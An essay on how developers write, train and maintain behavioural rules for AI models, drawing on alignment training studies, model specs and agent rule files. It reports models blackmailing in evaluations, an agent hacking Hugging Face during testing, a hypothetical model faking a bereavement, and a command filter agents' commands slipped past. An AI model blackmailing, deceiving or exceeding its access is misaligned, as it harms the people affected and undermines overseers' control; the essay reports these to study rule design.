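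The third dataset looked nothing like the tests. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the AI gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the best of the earlier ones, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved results on a broad automated audit of Claude's behaviour, which training on the test-like scenarios had not done.

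Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios before releasing it, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. This is overfitting, and it is hard to notice because the model now does well on the tests that revealed the fault. The staff would have the same problem if they trained a model on 10,000 examples of bereaved pet owners and then tested it with the tenant's message.

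The reasons may not account for the whole effect. Kutasov and colleagues compared better replies with worse ones, and the better replies usually contained better reasons, but they differed in other ways too. The most effective extra instructions also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Claude later rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1.

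They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail. The narration described the AI character's reasons as well as its actions. The documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards for harmless behaviour.

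Two smaller findings suggest that the earlier safety training had taught the model good behaviour partly as something that Claude does in a chat window. In one of the tests, Claude behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Nobody listing the features of the tenant's message would have thought to include the assistant's name. And when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary training conversations, the model improved faster on the tests, although it never needed the tools.

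### Documents that changed little

OpenAI had reported less encouraging results two months earlier, in work that built on *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). *Alignment Pretraining* trained fairly small models from scratch, with added documents about AIs that face a temptation and resist it. On multiple-choice questions about similar situations, the models' share of bad choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent.

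OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of these documents. A second model was trained on documents about AIs that gave in to the temptation, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the original study. On most of the chat tests, the model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. The model that had read about bad AIs did better on one test of concern for people's wellbeing. On tests with autonomous agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made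 AI misbehaviour more prominent for the model. If so, the documents' subject affected the model more than their recommendations did.

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote a list of good traits, then generated documents about a Gemini that has them and example chats that display them. Fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on the chats improved its results on all four safety tests, including one in which the model plays a therapist whose client has delusions. Training on the documents improved results on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which damaged the model's general abilities.

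One of those failures resembles the staff's problem. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and gave it examples of this. The model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The examples were sensible, but they all involved unclear requests, so always asking fit them just as well as asking only when a request was unclear. Similarly, if no user in a set of corrected replies is at risk, the model could learn to leave out crisis lines for everyone.

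The trait document that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team suspects this helped but did not test it separately.

### Two per cent of the examples

Baines and colleagues recreated the staff's predicament in an experiment. In an invented world, an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. It can follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work, or pick the cheapest crew. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both rules led to the same crew, so the examples could not show which rule the AI was following.

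When the two rules later disagreed, a model that had read documents about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and a model that had read documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with cases in which the rules disagreed and the AI chose the cheapest crew. The model that had read about the charter then followed it only 13 per cent of the time.

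The model's choice makes some sense, though they found it surprising, because the cheapest-crew rule fits all 8,192 examples and the charter fits only 98 per cent of them. A careful person looking for one rule behind the examples would probably switch too. But real training data contain mistakes. If 2 per cent of the staff's corrected replies wrongly withheld a crisis line from someone at risk, "never give a crisis line" would fit every example and rule C would not.

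Reading the documents protected the model more in the inbox test. When Baines and colleagues made 2 per cent of Qwen2.5's examples contradict the spec, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 per cent in the model that had read the documents, compared with 65 per cent in the model that had not. With 20 per cent contrary examples, the rate in the model that had read the documents rose to 67 per cent, the same as before any of this training, but still lower than in the model that had not read them.

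After the 164 contrary examples, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it what it believes would not have revealed the problem. Some models trained with rewards quoted the charter while reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. Google DeepMind likewise found that its early models could recall the desired traits before they reliably acted on them. To find out whether the model has learned rule C, the staff need to look at its replies to users, because a good explanation of the rule is weak evidence.

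Explanations also carried over only partly to rules the examples left out. In another version, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about the other two raised a large model's compliance with them from 19 to 53 per cent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

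### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | What the documents described | What training came next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, inbox test | The model's spec and the reasons for it | Examples that followed the spec | Large improvement far from the training examples |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and well-behaved fictional AIs | General examples, then in some runs rewards for harmless behaviour | Large improvement, and lasting gains in the runs with rewards |
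| OpenAI | Fictional AIs resisting temptation | Training in mathematics, coding and reasoning | Improvement only on similar questions |
| Google DeepMind | A Gemini with good traits | Chats displaying the same traits | Improvement on most tests |
| Baines and colleagues, crews | A charter for assigning crews | Examples that fitted two rules, or rewards | Large effect with consistent examples, small with rewards |

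The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words), while Li and colleagues used 41 million.

The content of the documents is a more plausible explanation, since OpenAI's model read about fictional AIs and not about its own rules. OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's spec among the things it has yet to try. But content is probably only part of the answer, because Kutasov and colleagues had some success with fiction, and OpenAI's documents did explain why each AI acted as it did.

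The training that followed the documents seems to matter more. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples that the documents explained, whereas OpenAI used mathematics and code, which gave its documents no examples of good conduct to explain. The best evidence comes from Baines and colleagues, who kept the documents the same and changed the next stage. The documents raised compliance with the charter by 34 percentage points when that stage used example answers, and by 8 points when it used rewards and no written-out reasoning. The gains that Kutasov and colleagues reported survived training with rewards, but those rewards favoured harmless behaviour and so pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

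OpenAI's models also scored much higher than the earlier small ones on the multiple-choice questions, whichever documents they were given, which left less room for improvement there. The method is evidently easy to get wrong, since Google DeepMind would have reported a failure too if it had stopped after its first few weeks.

Someone could test the main explanation by repeating OpenAI's experiment with documents about the model's own spec, followed by examples that match them. OpenAI still wants models to internalise the principles in its spec. It was exploring new training methods for this when it reorganised the spec in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

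Most of this disagreement is about midtraining documents. The evidence for putting reasons into the example conversations themselves is less contested, and a small team can add them without an extra stage of training. In the tenant's case, though, a corrected reply that explained why it contained no hotline would again give the tenant something they hadn't asked for. The staff could instead borrow the idea of the advice dataset and write a conversation in which a user says that a friend's dog has died and the friend wants help with a note to her landlord. The user is wondering whether to tell her to see a therapist. The reply can then explain what would make that a good idea and why, because the user wants to know.

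## When a rule should carry a condition

Under rule C, a model suggests professional help only when there are signs of risk, which it can misjudge. It may see danger in someone who is only sad, or miss it in someone who hides it well. A rule without the condition would leave less to misjudge, but it would apply in conversations where it makes no sense. Before the staff teach rule C to a model, they should check that the benefits of the condition outweigh the mistakes it will cause.

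### Four ways to write the landlord fix

The staff can write their correction as a universal rule, a conditional rule, a default or an open standard. An open standard states an aim and leaves the model to work out what that aim requires, as "drive safely" does for motorists.

| Form | The landlord fix | A suicidal tenant asks for the same note | A charity wants a helpline number in every reply of its app |
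|---|---|---|---|
| Universal rule | Never suggest professional help | The model stays silent | The charity can't have it |
| Conditional rule | Suggest professional help only where there are signs of risk | The model suggests help if it notices the signs | The charity can have it only for users who show signs of risk |
| Default | Do not suggest professional help unless the user or developer asks for it | The model stays silent unless someone has asked | The charity gets what it wants |
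| Open standard | Suggest professional help when a sensible friend would | It depends on what the model thinks a sensible friend would do | Unclear |

All four versions would have stopped the model from referring the tenant to the hotline, as long as the model agrees that a sensible friend would simply have written the note. A reviewer who turns the complaint straight into a ban gets the universal version, which is obviously bad. Capable companies also leave out conditions they need, as Google did when its Gemini model varied people's ethnicity even in historical pictures where that made no sense.

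Rules in practice often combine different kinds of condition. Anthropic's default of suggesting professional help, for example, has one condition for when it starts and another for who may stop it.

### Breadth and strength

A rule's strength is how hard it is to override, and it is separate from how many conversations the rule covers. OpenAI's October 2025 spec gave every instruction one of five levels of authority:

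- **Root:** nobody can override the rule in a conversation.
- **System:** OpenAI can vary the rule for a particular product or group of users, but developers and users can't.
- **Developer:** developers can override the rule, but only explicitly.
- **User:** users can override it too, again only explicitly.
- **Guideline:** a hint is enough. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has overridden the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

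How often a rule applies doesn't determine whether it should have exceptions. The guideline against swearing covers every conversation, but the assistant may swear when it is playing a pirate. The ban on helping to build biological weapons matters in very few conversations and has no exceptions.

People who have just read about a frightening failure may want to broaden a rule when the problem was that it was too weak. If a user talked the model out of a good rule, the developer can make the rule harder to override without broadening it. Weakening a rule would have helped the tenant less, because even if the hotline had been a default that users could switch off, the tenant would have learned that only after receiving it.

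OpenAI preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. Its root-level rules were mostly prohibitions, and when two of them conflicted, the model was supposed to do nothing. Doing nothing breaks no prohibition, but it would break a root-level duty to refer people in danger to a crisis line.

### What a misread condition costs

A rough calculation shows when a condition is worth adding. The numbers here are an illustration and not measurements. Take a rule that tells the model to do something, such as suggesting professional help when people raise emotional topics, and let:

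- *p* be the share of cases in which the rule is wrong;
- *c* be the cost of applying it in one of those cases;
- *k* be the cost of failing to apply it in a case that needs it;
- *m* be the rate at which the model misses the condition, and so fails to apply the rule where it should;
- *f* be the rate at which the model sees the condition falsely, and so applies the rule where it shouldn't.

The universal form makes only one kind of mistake, so its average cost is *pc*. The conditional form makes fewer mistakes of that kind but adds another, so its average cost is *pfc* + (1 − *p*)*mk*. The universal form is therefore cheaper when:

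*p*(1 − *f*)*c* < (1 − *p*)*mk*

The left side is the harm the condition prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. Suppose the model misreads the condition one time in ten in each direction, so *m* and *f* are both 0.1. If *c* is set to 1, *k* is the number of unwanted suggestions that are as bad as one missed case.

| Share of cases where the rule is wrong (*p*) | Cost of the universal form per 1,000 cases | Cost of the conditional form per 1,000 cases | The universal form is cheaper if *k* is above about |
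|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 5 + 95*k* | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 30 + 70*k* | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 95 + 5*k* | 171 |

When *p* is 0.05, the rule is right 19 times out of 20. For every 1,000 people, the condition then prevents 45 unwanted suggestions but withholds 95 needed ones. It is worthwhile only if withholding a needed suggestion is less than half as bad as making an unwanted one, which is unlikely for most rules worth having. Adding an exception in response to a complaint about such a rule may well do more harm than good, because the model will sometimes apply the exception to the 950 people for whom the rule was working.

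The old rule about emotional topics is probably closer to the last row, since most people who are sad are not in danger. The condition looks much better in that row, but it isn't clearly right. Failing someone who is suicidal could easily be more than 171 times as bad as annoying a grieving tenant. If it is, the old rule does less expected harm than rule C, so the tenant's complaint alone doesn't settle which rule is better.

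The staff can improve rule C by telling the model to interpret the condition generously. If *k* is 1,000 and the error rates are those above, rule C does 5,095 units of harm per 1,000 conversations, compared with 950 for the old rule. If the model treats even weak hints as signs of risk, it might miss only 1 in 100 of the people who need help, while giving an unneeded suggestion to 3 in 10 of the others. Rule C would then do 785 units of harm.

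They could also make each suggestion less annoying. If one sentence about support after the note bothers people a tenth as much as a hotline before it, the total annoyance from giving that sentence to every sad user is only 95. This assumes that the sentence helps people in danger as much as the hotline would, and that people keep reading it even when they see it every time they are sad. If they stop reading it, the universal form would fail some of those it was meant for.

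Real values of *m* and *f* are hard to find. The closest published figures may come from the Model Spec Evals, test scenarios that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the spec. Overall compliance was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. But these scores cover all kinds of rules and don't separate missed conditions from false alarms, so the staff would need to measure both on their own users' conversations.

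### Deciding in advance or case by case

Lawyers have long debated whether to use precise rules or open standards. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the choice in economic terms in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. For Kaplow, they differ in when somebody decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide this for a rule before anyone acts, while a standard leaves much of the decision to the driver at the time and the judge afterwards.

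A rule takes more work to write than a standard, but less work to apply each time. The more often a situation comes up, the stronger the case for a rule, because one careful decision replaces many separate ones. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will constantly talk to grieving people, so it makes sense to work out beforehand how it should respond. Other situations will come up only once, and nobody would write a rule for each of those.

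The analogy is weaker in two respects. A driver may need to pay a lawyer to find out what "excessive" means, whereas a model can apply a standard in seconds, so a rule saves less. But a court's decision about a standard can guide later courts, which gradually makes the standard more like a rule. A model's decision about one tenant doesn't guide its decision about the next unless the staff collect such decisions and write down what they agree with.

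Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how complicated the law should be. A rule can have 20 exceptions that a standard leaves out. Rule C is a rule whose condition, "signs of risk", is close to a standard. The staff could replace it with a checklist that includes giving away possessions and saying goodbye, which would make the model's behaviour easier to predict. But the model might then miss someone whose signs of distress aren't on the list. In the cost comparison, a checklist is worth having if it lowers *m* and *f*, which the staff can find out only by testing it.

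### When Anthropic and OpenAI want firm rules

Anthropic sets out the case for both sides. Clear rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense in three circumstances:

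- errors are so costly that it becomes critical to predict and check what the model will do;
- there is reason to doubt that individual judgment is robust enough;
- without a firm commitment, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

Outside these circumstances, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules. It compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom an employer would trust to act without a rigid checklist. In most cases, it wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to write any rule Anthropic might have given it.

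The tenant's case fits this preference, since offering a hotline needlessly does little harm and nobody gains much by tricking a chatbot into it. The suicidal tenant's case is harder because an error there would do severe harm, and a model that often misses signs of danger would also meet the second test. Anthropic's criteria can support judgment about sad users and a firm rule about users at risk, but the model has to use judgment to tell them apart.

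OpenAI also combines a small number of hard rules with many defaults, some of which should change more easily than others. Tone and style can follow hints in the conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks, so that the change is visible. Other rules depend on who the user is. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17, because teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. These principles add safeguards to the ordinary rules, which still apply.

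OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence alone cannot settle how to trade one value against another. It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is an objective test of success. If the only rule is to be helpful and safe, the model decides what to refuse and the public has no text to argue about. OpenAI adds that ambiguity becomes a more serious problem as models do more on their own.

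Its other reasons are more practical. A written policy lets users tell whether a surprising reply is a mistake or intended by the company, and it gives staff in different departments the same text to refer to. The model rarely has information about a user's full situation or what other safeguards exist, so a specific policy can reduce guesswork. Some policies make up for a model's limited intelligence and can become unnecessary as models improve. OpenAI once advised models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training.

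In one of its examples, which is close to the tenant's complaint, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first insists that the user address the ethics of selling tobacco. If a developer left this to judgment, two sensible people might well judge it differently, and then users couldn't know what to expect.

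Anthropic's argument is about whether the model will find the right action, while OpenAI's is largely about whether other people can predict and dispute what the model does. A model with excellent judgment would weaken Anthropic's case for rules but not OpenAI's. Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable than rules and accepts this in most situations. OpenAI doesn't think explicit rules can capture everything that matters, and it expects trust to depend increasingly on skills such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding bad surprises. In practice, both companies have a few absolute prohibitions and many defaults, so they differ mainly in how much they write down between the two.

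### OpenAI's revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI regrouped its spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. Approaching questions objectively remains a stronger default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

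For example, if a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, the model should give the arguments of both supporters and critics. By contrast, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a case in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets them correct it. This difference seems sensible because people may never find out that a summary of a court decision was biased, but they can easily object to a job ranking when the model tells them it is based on hours.

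The revision also moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level, which weakens the rule but doesn't narrow it. thezvi regrets this, but notes Claude Opus's opinion that it changes little about what users could already do. thezvi sees OpenAI's spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the revision may have widened the gap. This suggests that having five broad values need not mean having fewer firm rules.

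The new spec includes a good example of a condition that a model can't observe directly. A user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes what should happen next:

- If the user later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model asks one question, and places the order if the user confirms the exception.
- If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model places the order without asking anything.

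According to thezvi, the user can also skip the question by acknowledging the earlier request, for example by saying they want the cake even though they told the model not to allow it.

A rule against ordering any sweets would also have blocked the cupcake order. Adding the condition "on impulse" avoids this, but the model can't tell whether a craving is an impulse, so it asks the user. Asking reduces both kinds of error, but it slightly annoys the user in each doubtful case.

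thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this. Someone who asks for help resisting cake presumably expects to want cake, and a single question won't stop them for long. OpenAI's answer follows from its general principle that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person. If the model enforced the old instruction against the new one, it would be choosing between two versions of the user. A user could avoid that difficulty by asking in advance for a particular obstacle, such as a half-hour wait, and thezvi's proposal of "considerable friction" would allow something of the sort.

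The staff could also use a question in rule C, but it would work less well. Asking whether the tenant is safe before writing the note would be irritating, though less so than mentioning a hotline. A bigger problem is that people in danger, unlike people who want cake, often have reasons to lie and say they are fine.

### Showing a lesson only when it applies

The staff could put rule C in the system prompt, so that it is present from the start of every conversation, or show it to the model only when something detects signs of risk. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements for AI agents that learn from their own failures.

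Such agents often keep a file of lessons, such as "if repeated searches return nothing relevant, broaden the query". This lesson already includes a condition, but an agent that always has the lesson in its context must decide at every step whether it applies. In one shopping task, an agent with several such lessons found a product that matched the request, kept comparing alternatives, and never bought it.

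Sentry keeps the lessons outside the agent's view and works as follows:

1. It looks at the agent's latest action and its five most recent steps.
2. If the action has an invalid format, Sentry asks the agent to correct it. If the agent is going in circles or making claims that its observations don't support, Sentry diagnoses the failure and retrieves up to five lessons that match.
3. It uses those lessons to guide the agent's next step.
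4. It then watches up to ten further steps, and saves a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

To test the effect of showing lessons all the time, Ji and colleagues built a file of lessons from 50 tasks, then used it unchanged on 50 other tasks. Both versions of the agent received matching lessons after a failure, but one also had the whole file in view throughout. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and Mind2Web Replay uses recorded tasks from real websites.

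| | WebShop: average reward | Mind2Web Replay: average share of each task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Sentry with no lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Lessons shown only after a diagnosed failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same lessons also shown all the time | 0.296 | 0.599 |

Showing the lessons all the time removed more than half of the agent's gain from them on WebShop and a little under half on Mind2Web Replay. The agent still did better than with no lessons. Both versions used the same lessons, so the loss came from showing them more often.

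A second comparison supports this. ACE, an existing method, keeps its lessons in view throughout each task. When Ji and colleagues deleted ACE's lessons about failures, its score rose from 0.335 to 0.391 on WebShop and from 0.562 to 0.643 on Mind2Web Replay. On average, those lessons did more harm on tasks where they didn't apply than good on tasks where they did.

The benefit depends on diagnosing the failure correctly. In a separate test on WebShop, the full version of Sentry scored 0.468. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether the agent needed help, the score fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent given no help. Fixed triggers have a similar weakness. AgentGuard warns an agent when a page hasn't changed, which once helped an agent get out of an endless search. In a later task, the page stayed the same because the agent had correctly selected some options. The warning appeared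 anyway, and the agent left the page and lost its selections.

Sentry makes mistakes as well. In 86 per cent of 200 cases, human reviewers agreed with its decision about whether to intervene. In another 200 cases, Ji and colleagues ran the agent twice from the same point, once with Sentry's guidance and once without. The guided run scored better in 74 cases, the same in 101 and worse in 25. Across the four sets of tasks in the main comparison, the agent with Sentry also used tokens at about one and a half times the rate of the agent alone.

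The comparison of the two ways of showing lessons used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. A stronger model might be better at ignoring lessons that don't apply. Ji and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents run for longer and collect more lessons, but they haven't tested that. Advice on how to search a shop also differs from a rule about how to treat a grieving person. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a condition will work just because it's in the text. If the staff have a reliable detector for signs of risk, they could try waiting until it finds some before adding rule C's instruction to offer help. They could then compare the replies with those from a model that sees the rule every time.

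Training a model on a lesson only in certain situations is less reliable than showing it the lesson only in those situations, because a trained habit can spread to other situations, as happened with OpenAI's goblin reward.

### Conditions that people can fake

People can also lie about meeting a condition. If a model will explain how a pathogen spreads, but only to vaccine researchers, anyone can claim to be one. Anthropic thinks firm rules are useful in this situation. It wants Claude to keep to its hard constraints even if someone has convinced Claude that ethics requires breaking them. A person who knows that no argument will work has less reason to keep inventing new ones.

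When faking a condition is less dangerous, the developer can keep the condition and be more careful about the evidence for it. Under OpenAI's October 2025 spec, only OpenAI could supply system-level instructions, and it gave a user's age as one reason they might vary. A teenager therefore couldn't cancel one by telling the model to ignore it, but might still be able to hide their age.

A second condition can catch cases that the first one misses. In another example from the revised spec, reported by Clubic, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring bills of less than $5,000 without asking. A fraudster could send a bill below that limit. OpenAI wants the model to stop if the supplier's bank details have changed since the previous month, which is a familiar sign of this kind of fraud.

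The model itself could exploit a condition in someone else's rule. For example, a user might tell it to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline's staff might explain that they make exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model could get the fee cancelled by inventing a death in the family, but OpenAI forbids this, so the model has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

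Sometimes the best protection is to remove the condition. An agent might reason that its actions don't matter because it is only in a test, and it could be wrong. CNA notes that before revising its spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. thezvi reports that under the revised spec, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Here *c* is small and *k* is large, because an agent that is careful in a test wastes a little effort, but one that is careless because it mistook the real world for a test can damage someone else's systems.

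## Rules that are too narrow and rules that are too broad

A failure can come from the model misreading a good condition or from the staff writing a bad one. The staff can check the condition by comparing the rule with its reason. A rule is too narrow if it doesn't apply in some cases where its reason holds. It is too broad if it applies in some cases where its reason doesn't hold, and the same rule can have both faults.

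If the staff accept that crisis lines are for people in danger, a hotline is out of place in the 16 of the 32 situations listed earlier that show no sign of risk, and acceptable in the other 16. The table compares four of the candidate rules with that reason.

| Rule | Situations covered | Removes a hotline that is out of place | Leaves one that is out of place (too narrow) | Removes one that is acceptable (too broad) |
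|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dead pet and a request for a note | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| B. All writing tasks | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C. No signs of risk | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| D. Every conversation | 32 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Rule C gets a perfect score only because the table is scored on the assumption that the rule's reason is correct. Rule A is both too narrow and too broad. It is the narrowest of the four rules and does nothing for the user whose grandmother has died, but it also withholds a crisis line from a suicidal user who mentions a dead dog and asks for a note.

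Rules A and B each get 16 situations wrong. If the staff add the condition about a dead pet to rule B, it covers the same situations as rule A. It then removes four acceptable hotlines instead of eight, but leaves 12 bad ones instead of eight. If they add "no sign of risk" instead, rule B removes no acceptable hotlines and still leaves eight bad ones. So narrowing a broad rule improves it only if the new condition relates to the reason for the rule.

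### A command filter with both faults

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a real rule that was both too narrow and too broad. Every day, three AI agent tools edit Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's personal files, including job applications, language notes and a list of deadlines. Over six weeks, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures and their fixes in a ledger.

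One fix was a filter that reads each command before an agent runs it and blocks destructive ones. These include "git reset --hard", which throws away changes that nobody has saved to the project's history. The filter looks for patterns in the text of the command, and it went wrong in both directions:

- It blocked a harmless edit to the documentation because the text quoted a forbidden command. The same thing happened again weeks later.
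- It failed to recognise the forbidden command when an option came between "git" and "reset".

Both mistakes come from judging a command by its wording when the danger lies in its effect. A looser pattern would catch more versions of the command but also block more harmless text. The earlier rule about emotional topics had the same weakness, since it judged a message's danger by its topic.

In 74 recorded sessions, the filter blocked 13 of 19 commands that delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the project's shared history. These counts don't show how many of the 19 deletions it should have blocked.

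A rule can also be too narrow in where it applies. An agent once removed personal information from a file, then repeated it in the log entry about the removal. The scanner for private data did not check that part of the log.

### One form of stale text after another

The largest group in the ledger, 48 of the 118 failures, was documentation that no longer matched the files it described. On 24 September 2026, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that must change together. Wrong counts of scripts and skills (instruction files for particular tasks) then appeared, and checks for those were added on 3 October. References to scripts by their old names appeared next and were fixed on 9 October. After each fix, a new form of stale text appeared within one to nine days. On 14 October, two audits by AI models found 38 more stale statements.

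Each check stopped the kind of error it was written for. But the checks were meant to keep the documents accurate, and each covered only one way they could become inaccurate.

Asking a model to read everything and report what is out of date covers far more than a narrow check does. In tests on 47 known stale statements, one audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half, and three audits together found 64 per cent. At least 93 per cent of what the audits reported was correct. Because the audits missed many stale statements and each narrow check reliably caught the one thing it looked for, it made sense to use both.

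The ledger marks 39 failures as having recurred after a fix and only eight as having stayed fixed. This comparison is lopsided because a recurrence could be counted the next day, but a failure had to stay fixed for a week to count. Also, 57 of the 118 fixes corrected a document without adding a rule, so a recurrence doesn't always mean that a rule was too narrow.

### Rules whose failures have stopped

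Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five past failures on copies of the files, with and without the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each version three times.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in documents after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined the task) |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
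| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding unsaved notes | Command filter | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task will take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

Even without the fix, the model did not repeat three of the four failures it could have repeated. If a model no longer makes a mistake, a rule against that mistake can only produce false alarms, so a rule can become too broad even when its wording stays the same.

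Only the case of the reversed decision tested whether a written rule was still needed. In the cover-letter case, a written ban on long dashes stayed in place throughout, and only the automatic check was removed. In the unsaved-notes case, the model never came close to running the destructive command, so the filter was never triggered.

The study is also limited because it covers one person's files, and that person wrote most of the fixes, chose the replays and settled disagreements about how to classify the failures. The original failures happened on other models, so a newer model may not be the only reason they stopped. Even the clearest result, three failures out of three against none out of two, would occur by chance about one time in ten if the check made no difference. The replays are still a cheap way to find rules worth questioning, since all 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about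 $3.55.

### How narrow rules pile up

A team that writes a narrow rule after every failure will end up with a long list. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in the files that programmers write for coding agents, across 1,867 public projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39 instructions.

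People rarely removed instructions one at a time. Two thirds of the removed instructions were lost when someone cut at least three quarters of a file at once. Chakrabarti tracked 52 files through such a cut and found that they then resumed growing at 4.8 per cent per saved change, compared with 2.8 per cent before the cut.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there, so they don't dare to delete it:

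chance of deletion at a given age ≈ chance that someone can still recover the reason × chance that the instruction is no longer needed

In the projects studied, an instruction's chance of being deleted halved about every three saved changes. If it keeps halving, the total chance of deletion stays limited however many changes follow, and Chakrabarti estimates that people never delete about 75 per cent of instructions. A file that gains ten instructions with each saved change would permanently keep seven or eight of each ten.

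When nobody remembers why an instruction was added, testing can't easily show whether it is still needed. Two instructions may prevent the same failure, so removing either one does no harm, but removing both brings the failure back. To be certain which of 39 instructions are unnecessary, someone might have to test 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion.

Forgetting fits this pattern better than the other explanations Chakrabarti tested, but the evidence comes only from observing projects. Chakrabarti therefore also ran an experiment in which AI models maintained instructions for writing tasks with hidden requirements. After each round, a model learned only in general terms what had gone wrong. Some models could leave a note beside each instruction, recording the failure that led to it and what they thought had caused that failure.

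After 51 rounds, the set written without notes had about three times as many instructions as the original, while the set written with notes had only 1.4 per cent more. Both sets met 44 per cent of the hidden requirements, compared with about 86 per cent for the original instructions. One note shows how a model can keep patching the same failure. Told that replies had the wrong number of paragraphs, the model called for two blank lines between paragraphs, then three when the failure recurred.

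### Do people really patch?

Long rule files are weaker evidence of patching than they may seem, because a project can also need more rules as it grows. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why people made 504 rule changes in public projects built with AI coding tools. The most common reasons were extending the rules to new parts of a project (29 per cent) and supplying background information (27 per cent).

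Only 32 changes, or 6 per cent, corrected an error by the AI. Of those, 22 added a new rule, seven edited an existing rule and three deleted one. So people fixing an error usually add a rule, but these fixes account for a small part of the growth.

In a survey of 99 of the developers, however, 78 per cent said that they change rules to correct AI errors. Cai and colleagues suggest that frustrating errors are memorable. A simpler explanation is that the survey counted people, while the other analysis counted changes. A developer who has corrected one error and added 15 pieces of background information would truthfully report changing rules to correct errors.

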